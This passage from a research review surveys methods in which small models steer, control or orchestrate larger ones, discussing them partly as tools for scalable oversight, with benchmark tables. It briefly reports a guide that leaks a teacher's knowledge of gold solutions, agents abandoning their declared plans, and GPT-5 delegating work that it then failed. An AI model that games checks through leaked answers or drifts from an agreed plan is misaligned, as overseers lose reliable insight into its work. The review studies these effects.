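HumanEval is the better test of whether the guide learned something general. Showing the core model three similar solved problems from KodCode raised its score on KodCode but lowered it on HumanEval. Training the guide with the advisor recipe added 6.7 points over the prompted guide on KodCode but only 0.6 on HumanEval, while ExecTune's full gain on KodCode carried over to HumanEval.

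### Small size and low skill

On mathematics, the guide scored higher than the model it was steering, even before any training. It solved 73.39% of GSM8K alone, against 70.89% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the guide prompted but not trained, the pair scored 73.46%, almost exactly the guide's own score, as would be expected if Haiku mostly adopted the guide's reasoning. It is odd for a commercial model to score below a 1.7B model on school mathematics, so the prompt may not have brought out all that Haiku could do alone. If so, some of the 22.67-point gain comes from a low starting point.

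The ban on leaked answers restricts plans less in mathematics than it seems to. Most of the difficulty in a word problem is deciding which quantities to add or multiply, so a plan that lists those operations in order leaves the core model only the arithmetic, even though the plan never states the final number.

KodCode is a much better example of a weaker model improving a stronger one. The guide solved 47.47% of the problems alone and the core 68.69%, but the trained guide raised the core to 84.00%. On HumanEval, the two models were nearly level. One explanation for the KodCode gain is that planning a program and writing it are different skills. A very small model may see that a problem calls for comparing two sets and then make a mistake in the code, while the core writes clean code but sometimes overlooks a special case.

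This is hard to settle because ExecTune's published tables leave out two scores. The first is the trained guide's score when it works alone. The 47.47% was measured before training, and the guide may no longer have been the weaker model afterward. The second is the core's score when it writes its own plan first. Even the untrained guide's plans added 3.9 points on KodCode and 6.1 on HumanEval, so some of the benefit may come from having any plan at all.

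### What the teacher contributed

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the strategies used to train ExecTune's guide. It is far stronger than either Haiku model, and it had access to the solutions when it wrote them. Part of what the guide passes to the core at runtime is therefore knowledge learned from a stronger model. An overseer of the most capable models could not count on this help.

An example from the paper shows how closely the guide copied its teacher. The problem asks for a function that checks whether every book on a wish list is on a shelf. The trained guide's plan includes the sentence "The gold solution uses set intersection", even though the guide was given only the problem. It presumably picked up the phrase from its teacher, which had access to the gold solution.

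The same example only weakly supports the paper's explanation of why the guide helps. Lingam and colleagues say that imitation-trained guides tend to offer several competing directions, while ExecTune's plans are more executable. But the ExecTune plan for the book problem also lists several approaches and leaves the choice to the core. The advisor-trained guide's instruction was just to check each book with Python's "in" keyword, which seems at least as easy to carry out.

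The table gives a rough estimate of how much the teacher contributed. Imitation alone produced 36% to 40% of ExecTune's total improvement over the prompted guide on each benchmark. The advisor recipe, which uses no teacher, produced gains equal to 55% of that improvement on GSM8K and 59% on KodCode, but 5% on HumanEval. A small model can evidently learn a good deal about helping on familiar problems from the core's scores alone. Helping on unfamiliar ones seems to have depended on the teacher or on the changes to the reward. Training a guide with ExecTune's reward but without the imitation stage would separate these two explanations, but the paper has no such experiment.

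Where the understanding came from matters a great deal for scalable oversight, though not for a company that wants cheaper answers. People supervising the strongest model in existence have no stronger one to write the strategies. They might still have practice problems with known solutions, and a weaker teacher that could read the solutions might write useful plans. Lingam and colleagues tried older Sonnet models as teachers when they built their data, but they do not say how good the resulting guides were.

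### Plans for longer tasks

Lingam and colleagues tested only single-turn tasks, in which the guide writes one strategy and the core uses it once. They name tool use, long-horizon planning and recovery from mid-task failures as open problems. Later work on agents suggests that plans written in advance are less dependable in those settings.

A readable plan can still fail. In *Plan-and-Patch*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two 8B planners to write structured plans for simulated household chores and for crafting items in a game. Another 8B model followed each plan strictly. All 234 plans from each planner passed the format check, but only 44% to 46% of the household plans and 63% to 66% of the crafting plans succeeded. Without a plan, the same model succeeded on 38% of the chores and 48% of the crafting tasks. Rewriting the plans as prose with numbered steps raised success on the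 chores by 18 to 22 percentage points, so the form of a plan can matter more than having one. The planner and executor were the same size, so the study tests whether plans can be executed, not whether a weaker model can steer a stronger one.

The best form for a plan also depends on the model that reads it. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, plans from a 72B Qwen model worked best as narrative when GPT-4.1 mini carried them out and as pseudocode when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. ExecTune tunes each guide to one core, and Lingam and colleagues did not test a trained guide with a different core. A company that upgraded its core might have to retrain the guide.

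Agents with more freedom often abandon the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examined agents that first choose a structure for their plan and then act step by step. Across three benchmarks, only 22% to 45% of runs kept to the declared structure, and runs with longer plans did so less often. These agents departed from their own plans, so there is little reason to expect agents to follow a small model's plan more closely.

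Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing ExecTune's arrangement on multi-step tasks, in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*. As a baseline for their own method, they trained a 27B model to write guidance before Claude Sonnet 4.5 began a task. The agent's success rose from 54.6% to 69.2% on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 website tasks, it rose from 72.7% to 74.3%, a gain of fewer than three tasks. Simply giving the agent a record of the most similar task it had solved did about as well on both, at 70.2% and 73.3%.

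Wang and colleagues argue that planning advice mostly repeats what a strong agent already knows, and that the agent doesn't know how a particular environment will respond. The figures fit this explanation, since ScienceWorld has peculiar rules and ordinary websites are familiar. Results from Agrawal and colleagues are also consistent with it, although their advisors write before every response rather than only at the start. Their trained advisors added only 2.5 points on the ordinary tasks in BFCL-v3, with either Gemini or Claude. They added between 7.5 and 14.6 points when a tool or a piece of information was missing, or the context was very long.

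There is also evidence against using a small planner for long tasks. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided a web agent into a planner, an actor that clicks and types, and a memory manager, and varied the size of each. Success rose with the logarithm of model size, with a slope of 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager. Doubling the planner's size therefore raised success by about a third more than doubling the actor's. The slopes come from fits to a few models, and this planner has more to do than ExecTune's guide because it updates its plan at every step. Still, the results favour the reverse of ExecTune's arrangement, with the larger model planning and the smaller one acting.

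A plan written at the start also can't respond to what the agent finds. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that identified the actress it needed with its first query, then made three more queries about the same film. The paper's steering model monitors the run and intervenes when the agent drifts. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, it added 1.84 points before training and 6.66 after, with slightly less than one intervention per task.

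## Small models that steer a larger model's text as it is written

A small model can steer a larger one while it writes, as well as giving it advice or a plan beforehand. One group of methods trains a small controller to choose what kind of reasoning step comes next. Proxy-tuning, an older method, uses small models to change how probable each next word is. Both aim to change how the larger model works or expresses itself while leaving the solution to it.

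### Opening the next paragraph

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ACTS, a method for steering reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. At each paragraph break in that working, a second model, the controller, picks one of seven strategies: understand the problem, plan, execute a calculation or deduction, explore another approach, check, summarize, or conclude. The controller then writes the first few words of the next paragraph, such as "Let me double-check" for a check. The steered model continues from those words as if it had written them, and never receives the name of the strategy.

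The user also sets a budget of reasoning tokens. Each time the controller acts, it receives the latest paragraph and the percentage of the budget left. Nothing cuts the reasoning off when the budget runs out, so the controller has to bring it to a close.

The team trained the controller on 7,500 pieces of mathematical reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, split at paragraph breaks. A 32B model labelled each paragraph with a strategy and copied out its opening words. On a problem about which of two logarithms is larger, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning starts with "Okay, so I need to figure out whether" (understand), then "First," (plan), then "Alternatively, maybe I can use" (explore), and concludes more than 20 steps later. The controller learned to produce each label and opening from what came before it. The length of each piece served as its budget, so every example would have ended with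 no budget left. To vary this, the team added copies with rescaled budgets that ended with up to 40% unused.

Reinforcement learning followed, with a 7B steered model. If $b$ is the fraction of the budget left at the end, negative when the model has overspent, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,\min(b, 0) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -0.5\,|b| & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

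A correct answer gets a reward of 1 within the budget and 0.8 if the reasoning runs 40% over. A wrong answer gets −0.3 if 60% of the budget is unused and 0 if the model has used all of it, which discourages the controller from giving up early on hard problems. Correct answers get the same reward anywhere within the budget, so the amount of reasoning saved depends heavily on the budget the user chooses.

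The training uses a version of GRPO that does not divide by the spread of rewards within a group, so a larger penalty keeps its full effect. In ExecTune, this division probably weakened the effect of larger penalties.

### One problem, with and without the controller

The problem in one published example is to find the smallest positive multiple of 450 whose digits are all zeros and ones. Such a number must end in 00, and its count of ones must be a multiple of nine, so the answer is 11,111,111,100.

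Without steering, the 7B model found this number early and then kept looking for a smaller one. It tried 10,111,111,100, counted nine ones where there are eight, and accepted it. It searched for a long time without finding anything better. It also got a division wrong that should have exposed the miscount, and the incorrect result seemed to confirm the number. The model gave the wrong answer after 11,178 tokens.

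With the controller, the model worked out that the number must end in two zeros and that the count of ones must be a multiple of nine. The controller then opened paragraphs with "But wait, actually" and "Wait, no", which made the model recheck its reasoning several times. The model confirmed that adding a zero would only make the number longer, and answered correctly after 1,948 tokens.

The controller ended the reasoning before the steered run reached the false candidate, so it avoided the counting error without detecting it. A single example is also weak evidence, since the 7B model solves over 90% of this benchmark's problems without help and might have solved this one on a second try.

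### Results for three steered models

The controller has 4 billion weights, more than the smallest model it steered. Xia and colleagues tested it with two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, which have 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and with Qwen3-8B, which is much more capable than the 7-billion-weight model despite its similar size. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

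| % correct, alone → steered | 1.5B model | 7B model | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.6 → 82.8 | 92.6 → 85.2 | 97.2 → 95.2 |
| AMC | 63.1 → 65.1 | 83.1 → 79.8 | 89.2 → 86.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0 → 36.7 | 51.3 → 60.0 | 76.0 → 73.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 42.5 → 45.9 | 59.6 → 58.1 | 67.7 → 66.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 18.2 → 30.1 | 38.9 → 46.8 | 58.8 → 58.6 |
| Tokens saved | 38–64% | 37–57% | 20–37% |

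Steering raised average accuracy across the five benchmarks by 5.0 points for the 1.5B model and 0.9 points for the 7B model. For Qwen3-8B, the most capable of the three, it saved tokens but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The team did not test steering on any model larger than 8B.

The gains were largest on GPQA, even though the controller had trained only on mathematics. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models' tendency to produce long, confused reasoning, which a controller can stop in any subject. But GPQA questions have four options, so the 1.5B model's baseline score of 18.2% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The model probably often failed to give a usable answer, and some of the gain may come from getting it to finish.

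The gains on AIME depend on the token budget. At five budgets from about 2,500 to 12,500 tokens, the steered 7B model scored 29.3%, 42.7%, 51.3%, 60.0% and 58.0%. The team reports the best score, 60.0%. A user without an answer key would not know which budget to choose, and the next smaller budget, which scored 51.3%, gave no gain over the model alone.

On MATH-500, the 7B model lost 7.4 points, so steering made it fail at least 8% of the problems it would otherwise have solved. The token limit probably caused much of this loss, because the user allowed 1,580 tokens and the model wrote more than 4,000 without steering.

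The team also broke down the token savings at the smallest budget where the steered model matched its unsteered accuracy. Problems that the model got right unsteered but wrong when steered accounted for less than 5% of the tokens saved. This figure does not show that steering rarely turned right answers wrong. Since accuracy was unchanged, steering must have done so about as often as it turned wrong answers right. These problems add little to the savings because a model's correct attempts tend to be short, which leaves few tokens to save.

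Saving tokens also does not always save much computation. The team estimated that the two models together used about 74% of the computation of the 7B or 8B model alone, but 99% for the 1.5B model, because running the larger controller used nearly as much computation as it saved.

### Learning when to leave the model alone

*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler controller of the same size, with four actions. "Continue" adds nothing to the reasoning. The other three each insert a fixed sentence telling the steered model to keep only the essential steps, go straight to the answer, or state its conclusion and stop. The method uses neither a budget nor imitation of expert reasoning. The reward is −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for being shorter than other right answers to the same problem. For example, if three correct attempts take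 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, their rewards are 1.5, 1.25 and 1.

Training mostly made the controller intervene less. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the untrained controller chose a faster derivation at 87% of its decisions and "continue" at fewer than 1%, but after training it chose "continue" at 77%. Much larger models that had not been trained for the job also tended to hurry the steered model. With GPT-5.6-Luna as controller, a 7B model's score on MATH-500 fell from 85.2% to 76.4%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion weights, it fell slightly to 84.6%, and with the trained 4B controller it rose to 88.0%. The advisors that Agrawal and colleagues trained also learned to give advice less often, so general capability does not seem to be enough for a model to judge when not to intervene.

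On GPQA, however, four of the five untrained controllers raised the 7B model's score by 5 to 8 points, compared with 9.6 for MetaCtrl. Almost any pressure to finish apparently produces much of the benefit on those questions.

Wen and colleagues then used the controller, unchanged, with larger models. For models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the average score over four benchmarks rose by 5.7 points at 7B and fell by 0.2 at 32B, while token use still fell by about half. The average rose by 3.5 points with Qwen3-8B and 3.1 with Qwen3-14B. The controller therefore shortens larger models' reasoning more reliably than it improves it.

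Even the gains need some caution because they depend on how well the unsteered model performs. Wen and colleagues took the unsteered scores from earlier papers, which always had the model write its most probable next token. This setting can make reasoning models repeat themselves. They report that Qwen3-8B scores 63.3% on AIME alone and 66.7% with MetaCtrl. Xia and colleagues measured 76.0% for the same model alone in the ACTS experiments, which sampled tokens at random from an adjusted probability distribution. On all four benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scores lower with MetaCtrl than it does unsteered in the ACTS experiments. Other differences in test conditions may explain some of this gap, but part of MetaCtrl's gain may come from correcting problems that a better setting would have avoided.

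Wen and colleagues also used ACTS to steer 14B and 32B models, and each scored 16.7 points lower on AIME than it did without ACTS. This is weak evidence that ACTS fails at larger scales, because Wen and colleagues set a budget of 5,000 tokens for problems on which the models alone used about 10,000. Xia and colleagues had given Qwen3-8B nearly 14,000 tokens. On GPQA, where the budget was also tight, both models did slightly better with ACTS.

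### A 1B controller and a 70B model

*rSIM* (Chen, Li and Niu, ACL 2026) has the widest size gap between the steering model and the model it steers. The team trained small planners to choose among nine strategies, including self-reflection, decomposition and validation, before each reasoning step. They trained the planner together with a small model that it steered, so the steered model was not frozen at that stage. They then attached the finished planner to other models without further training.

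With a 1B planner, Llama 3.3 70B improved from 77.0% to 83.2% on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The arithmetic used for the tax advisor shows that the planner corrected at least 27% of the failures and turned at most 22% of the successes into failures. The untrained 1B model solves only 30.6% of these problems on its own. The planner cannot pass on a solution, because it can only choose among nine fixed instructions. This rules out over-advising, which makes the Advisor Models results hard to interpret. The result is therefore among the better evidence that a weak model can help a much stronger one.

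The choice of strategy matters, not just the extra prompting. An untrained 3B planner raised the 70B model's score to only 79.1%, while a trained one raised it to 86.3%. An untrained 70B planner reached 84.0%, so training let a 1B planner do nearly as well as an untrained one 70 times its size. The benefit was much smaller on financial questions, where the 1B planner raised the score from 48.0% to 49.3%, or two questions out of 150. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the specialist knowledge those questions require.

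A much smaller controller can also be useful. The one in *RL of Thoughts* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) has only 2,566 weights, compared with 1 billion in rSIM's planner. After each step, the steered model rates its own work from 1 to 3 on seven points, such as whether the calculation is correct and how close the solution is. The controller receives only these ratings, not the problem itself, and chooses whether the model should reason one more step, break the problem down, compare several plans, refine the last step or finish. There are at most 2,187 combinations of ratings, so a lookup table could replace the controller.

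With the controller, Qwen2.5-14B reached 51.3% accuracy on GPQA, compared with 45.5% for the best rival method, but on MATH the difference was only 80.4% to 80.0%. Some of the improvement over a single attempt comes from running each problem several times and discarding inconsistent results, rather than from the controller. The controller's policy seems to generalize very well across models, since a controller trained with an 8B Llama model did slightly better with Qwen2.5-14B than one trained with Qwen2.5-14B itself.

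| Controller | Size | Steered model | MATH alone, % | MATH steered, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL of Thoughts | 2,566 weights | Qwen2.5-14B | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| rSIM | 1B | Llama 3.3 70B | 77.0 | 83.2 |
| MetaCtrl | 4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| ACTS | 4B | Qwen3-8B | 97.2 | 95.2 |

MetaCtrl and ACTS used MATH-500, a subset of the same benchmark. They also steer reasoning models, which already reflect and check at length, and mainly make them do less of it. The other two systems steer Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, ordinary chat models that write fairly short solutions, and make them do more. RL of Thoughts roughly tripled the output of Qwen2.5-14B on these problems.

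Two studies disagree about whether a controller should prompt a model to check its work. When Chen and colleagues removed self-reflection from their planner's options, a small chat model's score on MATH fell from 45.2% to 36.9%, a larger drop than from removing any other strategy. When Wen and colleagues added a "check" action to MetaCtrl, the steered reasoning model's score on AIME fell from 56.7% to 42.7%. The results probably differ because a controller's reminders to check help less as models learn to check their own work.

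### What the controller has to understand

A controller of this kind has to recognise whether the steered model has a candidate answer, whether it has checked that answer, and whether it is making progress or repeating itself. It can do this without being able to solve the problem, which is why a controller trained on mathematics can help with science questions.

Choosing the right moment for each strategy still matters. In a test run before the reinforcement learning stage, Xia and colleagues replaced their controller's strategies with random ones. Accuracy on AIME fell from 56.7% to 41.3% at one budget, and the model used about 30% more tokens. Replacing the controller's own openings with the most common phrase for each strategy lowered accuracy to 49.3%, so the wording also matters. Choosing the words also lets the controller supply a little content. In the logarithm example, one opening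 that it learned to copy is "A/B", the ratio that the step then calculates. MetaCtrl and rSIM use fixed sentences, so they can't add content this way.

Deciding whether to stop is harder, because stopping is right only if the answer is correct or more work would not improve it. A controller can often rely on superficial signs. Xia and colleagues found that the weaker models' wrong attempts at GPQA ran much longer than their correct ones, so a controller can use long, wavering reasoning as a warning sign even if it can't follow the science. A stronger model shows fewer such signs. If its mistakes are as brief and confident as its correct work, the controller has to judge the substance, which brings back the problem of a weak verifier.

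RL of Thoughts describes failures in which the controller gave the model the wrong instruction. In one problem, the model derived a wrong equation but rated its work as correct, so the controller had it compare plans instead of fixing the equation. In another, the model had a correct intermediate result and had rated it correctly, but the controller asked for a refinement anyway, and the model replaced the result with a wrong one and failed. Hao and colleagues describe such failures as a minority but do not say how often they occur.

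All four controllers work on single problems in mathematics, science, code or finance. Tool calls interrupt an agent's reasoning, however, and stopping the agent too soon may leave a file half edited. The monitor that Shen and colleagues trained for search agents is closer to that setting, although it adds guidance between actions rather than writing the agent's next words.

### Shifting the probability of each word

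*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced proxy-tuning, a method meant to reproduce the effect of training a large model without changing its weights. At every token, the method takes the difference between two versions of a small model, one before and one after training, and applies it to the large model.

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Proxy-tuning calculates a new score for each token:

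$$s = s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{small, trained}} - s_{\text{small, untrained}}$$

A standard formula then converts each token's score $s$ into a probability proportional to $e^s$. Suppose someone asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and only three words in the vocabulary could begin the reply.

| Next word | Large | Small, trained | Small, untrained | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
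|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 24% |
| No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 24% | 67% |
| Well | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9% | 9% |

The large model initially favours the popular myth. Training shifted the small model from "Yes" towards "No", and adding that shift to the large model's scores reverses its preference. The trained small model's three scores are equal, so it would not have favoured any answer on its own. The combination can therefore be better than either model, because it adds the shift from the small model's training to the large model's knowledge.

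Liu and colleagues used a pair of 7B models to steer the 13B and 70B Llama 2 models. Both large models and one of the 7B models were raw text predictors, while the other 7B model had been further trained as a chat assistant. On average, this method, called proxy-tuning, closed 88% of the performance gap between the raw 70B model and the chat version that Meta had trained directly.

The average doesn't show that proxy-tuning brought the 70B model much closer to the chat version in behaviour than in skill. On open-ended instructions, its win rate against a reference model rose from 3.7% to 88.0%, or 97% of the way to the chat version. On a test where the model is prompted to continue hateful statements, toxic replies fell from 67.4% to zero. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, only 53% of the way to the chat version's 51.8%. In an analysis of individual words, proxy-tuning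 had the most influence on stylistic words and words that structure reasoning, which fits this pattern.

The trained 7B model was also stronger than the raw 70B model on these tests. It solved 23.0% of the mathematics problems by itself, against 9.6% for the 70B model, which had more knowledge but had not been trained to answer questions. On a set of practical Python tasks, a 7B model trained on code scored 53.6% alone, but using it to steer the 70B model gave only 50.6%. Mixing in a general model's scores can worsen results when the small model already specializes in the task.

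Weak-to-strong search, another method from 2024, applies the same pair of small models to longer stretches of text. The large model writes several possible continuations, and a program scores each one by how much more probable it is under the trained small model than under the untrained one. The program keeps the best continuation and repeats the process. Because the small models only help select from text the large model has written, the method avoids adding up scores token by token.

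The original proxy-tuning method generally requires all the models to divide text into the same tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by having the models predict bytes, the units in which computers store characters. This let a pair of 1B OLMo 2 models steer Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family. The steered model consistently beat both the raw Llama model and the trained 1B model.

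Researchers have also used word-level steering to control the length of reasoning models' output. BudgetGuidance, a 2025 method that Xia and colleagues used as a baseline, has a small predictor adjust each token's probability to keep the reasoning near a budget. In their tests, it cut Qwen3-8B's tokens on AIME by 44%, but accuracy fell from 76.0% to 44.0%. ACTS lost far less accuracy but cut tokens by only 25%, so the two accuracy losses are not directly comparable. With the 7B model, BudgetGuidance cut tokens by 10% and lost almost no accuracy.

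Here the small model has to understand which style or behaviour to favour in a given context. A 7B model that has learned to decline a hateful request can pass that tendency to a 70B model without matching the larger model's knowledge. For oversight, this may be more useful than a gain in mathematics. But the base Llama models had no aims that would lead them to resist steering, and adjusting each word's probability does not guarantee what the whole text will say.

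### Access to the larger model

RL of Thoughts needs the least access to the steered model, because it uses only ordinary prompts and replies. Hao and colleagues used it with GPT-4o mini, whose weights are private. ACTS and MetaCtrl have to read the reasoning as the steered model writes it, stop the model at a paragraph break, insert text and let it continue. This is simple with an open model running on one's own machines, but companies that sell access to reasoning models often hide the raw reasoning or show only a summary.

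Full proxy-tuning needs the score of every token in the vocabulary at every step. But Liu and colleagues applied a limited version to GPT-3.5, using only the five most probable tokens, and improved its answers about recent events. A developer supervising its own model already has full access to the scores, so the restrictions mainly affect customers and outside researchers.

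## Small models that assign work to larger ones

A small model can direct several larger ones by deciding which of them handles each part of a task, what instructions each one gets and when the work is finished. Developers call this orchestration. The best-documented examples are ToolOrchestra, from NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, and the Conductor, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In their developers' tests, both systems outscored every model they directed. The small model's contribution is less clear, because a system that can use several strong models might outscore any one of them almost regardless of what directs it.

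### ToolOrchestra

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained Qwen3-8B as an orchestrator that solves tasks over up to 50 turns. On each turn, it reasons about what to do next and calls a tool. Its tools include web search, a program that runs code, and other models, such as GPT-5, the cheaper GPT-5-mini, and open models that specialise in mathematics or programming. The orchestrator's prompt describes each model's strengths. Another language model wrote these descriptions based on each model's work on ten sample tasks.

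The reward for an attempt is

$$R = \begin{cases} \sum_k p_k\, m_k & \text{if the attempt succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

where each $m_k$ measures something the user may care about, such as correctness, low cost, speed or use of a favourite tool. The method rescales each measure so that the lowest value in a group of attempts is 0 and the highest is 1. The weights $p_k$ express the user's priorities. If correctness and cost each have a weight of 1 and nothing else counts, a successful attempt earns 2 if it is the cheapest in a mixed group and 1 if it is the most expensive. When every attempt succeeds, correctness drops out of the sum and the orchestrator learns only to save money. The team also varied the available tools and their prices during training, so that the orchestrator would not depend on a fixed set.

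The tests were Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert-level questions in many subjects; FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles; and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. Costs are averages over HLE and FRAMES.

| Model in charge | Tools | HLE, % | FRAMES, % | τ²-Bench, % | Cents per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
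| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Basic and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |

Access to the other models accounts for 80% to 85% of the improvement over Qwen3-8B with basic tools. Training added the remaining 6.5 to 7.9 points, without which the system would have scored below GPT-5 on all three tests. Training also cut the cost by two-thirds. The untrained model called GPT-5 six times per task on average, while the trained one called it 1.6 times and used GPT-5-mini and a 32B open model about as often.

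The evidence that the orchestrator saves money is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. It cost less than a third as much as GPT-5, but its lead in accuracy over GPT-5 with basic tools was at most 2.5 points. On τ²-Bench, that lead also depends on the test conditions. OpenAI reports a score of 84.2% for GPT-5, which is higher than the orchestrator's, though Su and colleagues could not reproduce it.

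GPT-5 did much worse when it could delegate, because it gave most of the work to GPT-5-mini. In a pilot test, the prompt included an instruction to get the best results at the lowest cost, which may have encouraged this. Claude Opus 4.1 instead called GPT-5 most of the time, and its HLE score rose from 19.8% to 34.6%. Neither model had been trained to delegate, and neither seems to have been good at judging when a cheaper model would be enough.

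The team then replaced the other models with ones the orchestrator had not trained with, including Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5. The orchestrator scored 22.0%, 73.8% and 48.8% on the three tests. It still beat Claude Opus 4.1 working with basic tools, at less than half the cost, so its skill transferred. But its scores on HLE and τ²-Bench fell by 15 and 31 points, so it relies heavily on the models it directs.

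### The Conductor

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7B model, the Conductor, that reads a question and plans up to five steps before any work starts. For each step, it chooses a model, writes an instruction and specifies whether the model will receive the results of earlier steps. The last model's output becomes the answer. For one programming problem, the Conductor told one model to devise an efficient algorithm and another to implement it in Python.

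A workflow earns a reward of 0 if the software cannot parse it, 0.5 if the final answer is wrong and 1 if it is right. The reward does not depend on cost. The prompt identifies the available models only by number, so the Conductor must learn each model's strengths from the rewards. It wrote 51,200 workflows during training, on 960 problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

The workers included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all 2025 models that their makers have since replaced. With the workers allowed to reason at length, the Conductor averaged 77.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5 alone. Picking the best single model for each benchmark would have averaged 75.8%, so the Conductor's lead over that approach was only about 1.5 points.

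Across the same seven benchmarks, the Conductor beat the best model for each by an average of 6.2 points when the team limited each worker to 4,096 tokens and minimal reasoning, but by only 1.4 points without those limits. Orchestration therefore added less when the workers were more capable. Part of the decline occurred because some scores were already near the maximum, such as 99.4% on MATH-500. The Conductor had also trained only with restricted workers.

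The Conductor also costs more than a single model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it cost 0.9 cents per question, while one answer from GPT-5 would cost about 0.3 cents (five cost 1.4 cents). The Conductor spends more to improve the answer, unlike ToolOrchestra, which saves money by giving easy work to cheap models.

Unlike the basic version, an extended version of the Conductor reads the answer its workers produce, then either accepts it or writes a new workflow. This raised the score on BigCodeBench, a programming test, from 37.8% to 40.0%, or about three tasks out of 148. GPT-5 often broke the test's formatting rules, and the Conductor shifted work to Claude and Gemini in its second attempts.

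### Good direction or good workers

Nielsen and colleagues ran two comparisons that help separate the Conductor's contribution from the workers'. In one, they made GPT-5 the only worker. In the other, they replaced the Conductor with GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted but not trained for the job.

| % correct | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 | BigCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.9 | 90.8 | 37.5 | 84.8 |
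| Conductor, GPT-5 as only worker | – | 93.3 | 33.5 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5 as director | 67.4 | 93.3 | 33.1 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as director | 70.3 | 93.3 | 35.1 | 87.6 |
| Trained Conductor | 83.9 | 93.3 | 37.9 | 87.5 |

On AIME, every arrangement reached the same score. On GPQA, having several models to choose from mattered, but Gemini directed them as well as the Conductor did. Training made a clear difference only on the two programming tests, mainly LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 and Gemini assigned programming work to models that were bad at it, and had no feedback to correct them. The Conductor was trained on older LiveCodeBench problems, where it learned which models to use. GPT-5 solved 82.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems when it worked alone, so by delegating it failed at least 19% of the problems it could have solved.

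Neither team tested random assignment. The nearest comparison is Mixture-of-Agents, an older method that collects an answer from every worker and has a randomly chosen worker combine them. With restricted workers, Mixture-of-Agents averaged 62.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 64.1% for Gemini alone and 72.4% for the Conductor. Wrong answers from the weaker models often misled the model that combined them.

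The wording of the instructions mattered less than the choice of models, except in programming. Nielsen and colleagues retrained the Conductor so that every worker received the same request to solve the user's question. This lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 5.7 points and the other three scores by less than one point each. A 3B Conductor learned to pick the same models as the 7B version but wrote poorer instructions and scored lower. The Conductor's instructions presumably need to be executable, as ExecTune's plans do.

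### Learning to choose tools

*Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) provides separate evidence that choosing well is a narrow skill. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters to pick the tools a request requires from a catalogue of 1,419. The model splits the request into steps, a search program finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model selects one.

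Training rewards a plan when each step leads the search program to a different required tool, preferably at the top of the search results. Suppose a request needs a flight tool and a hotel tool, and the model writes three steps. The search program returns the flight tool in first place for one step, the hotel tool in fourth place for another and nothing useful for the last. Precision is 2/3, because two of the three steps led to a required tool. Recall is (1 + 1/4)/2, or 0.625, because a tool in fourth place counts for a quarter. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, about 0.65.

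On 2,124 test requests, the trained models chose exactly the right set 37.6%, 40.3% and 41.5% of the time, in order of size. All three outperformed Llama-4-Maverick, the 402B model from 2025 that wrote the examples they imitated at the start of training. Maverick scored 30.6% with the best of four prompting methods. An 8B model trained by reinforcement learning alone, without those examples, scored 35.7%.

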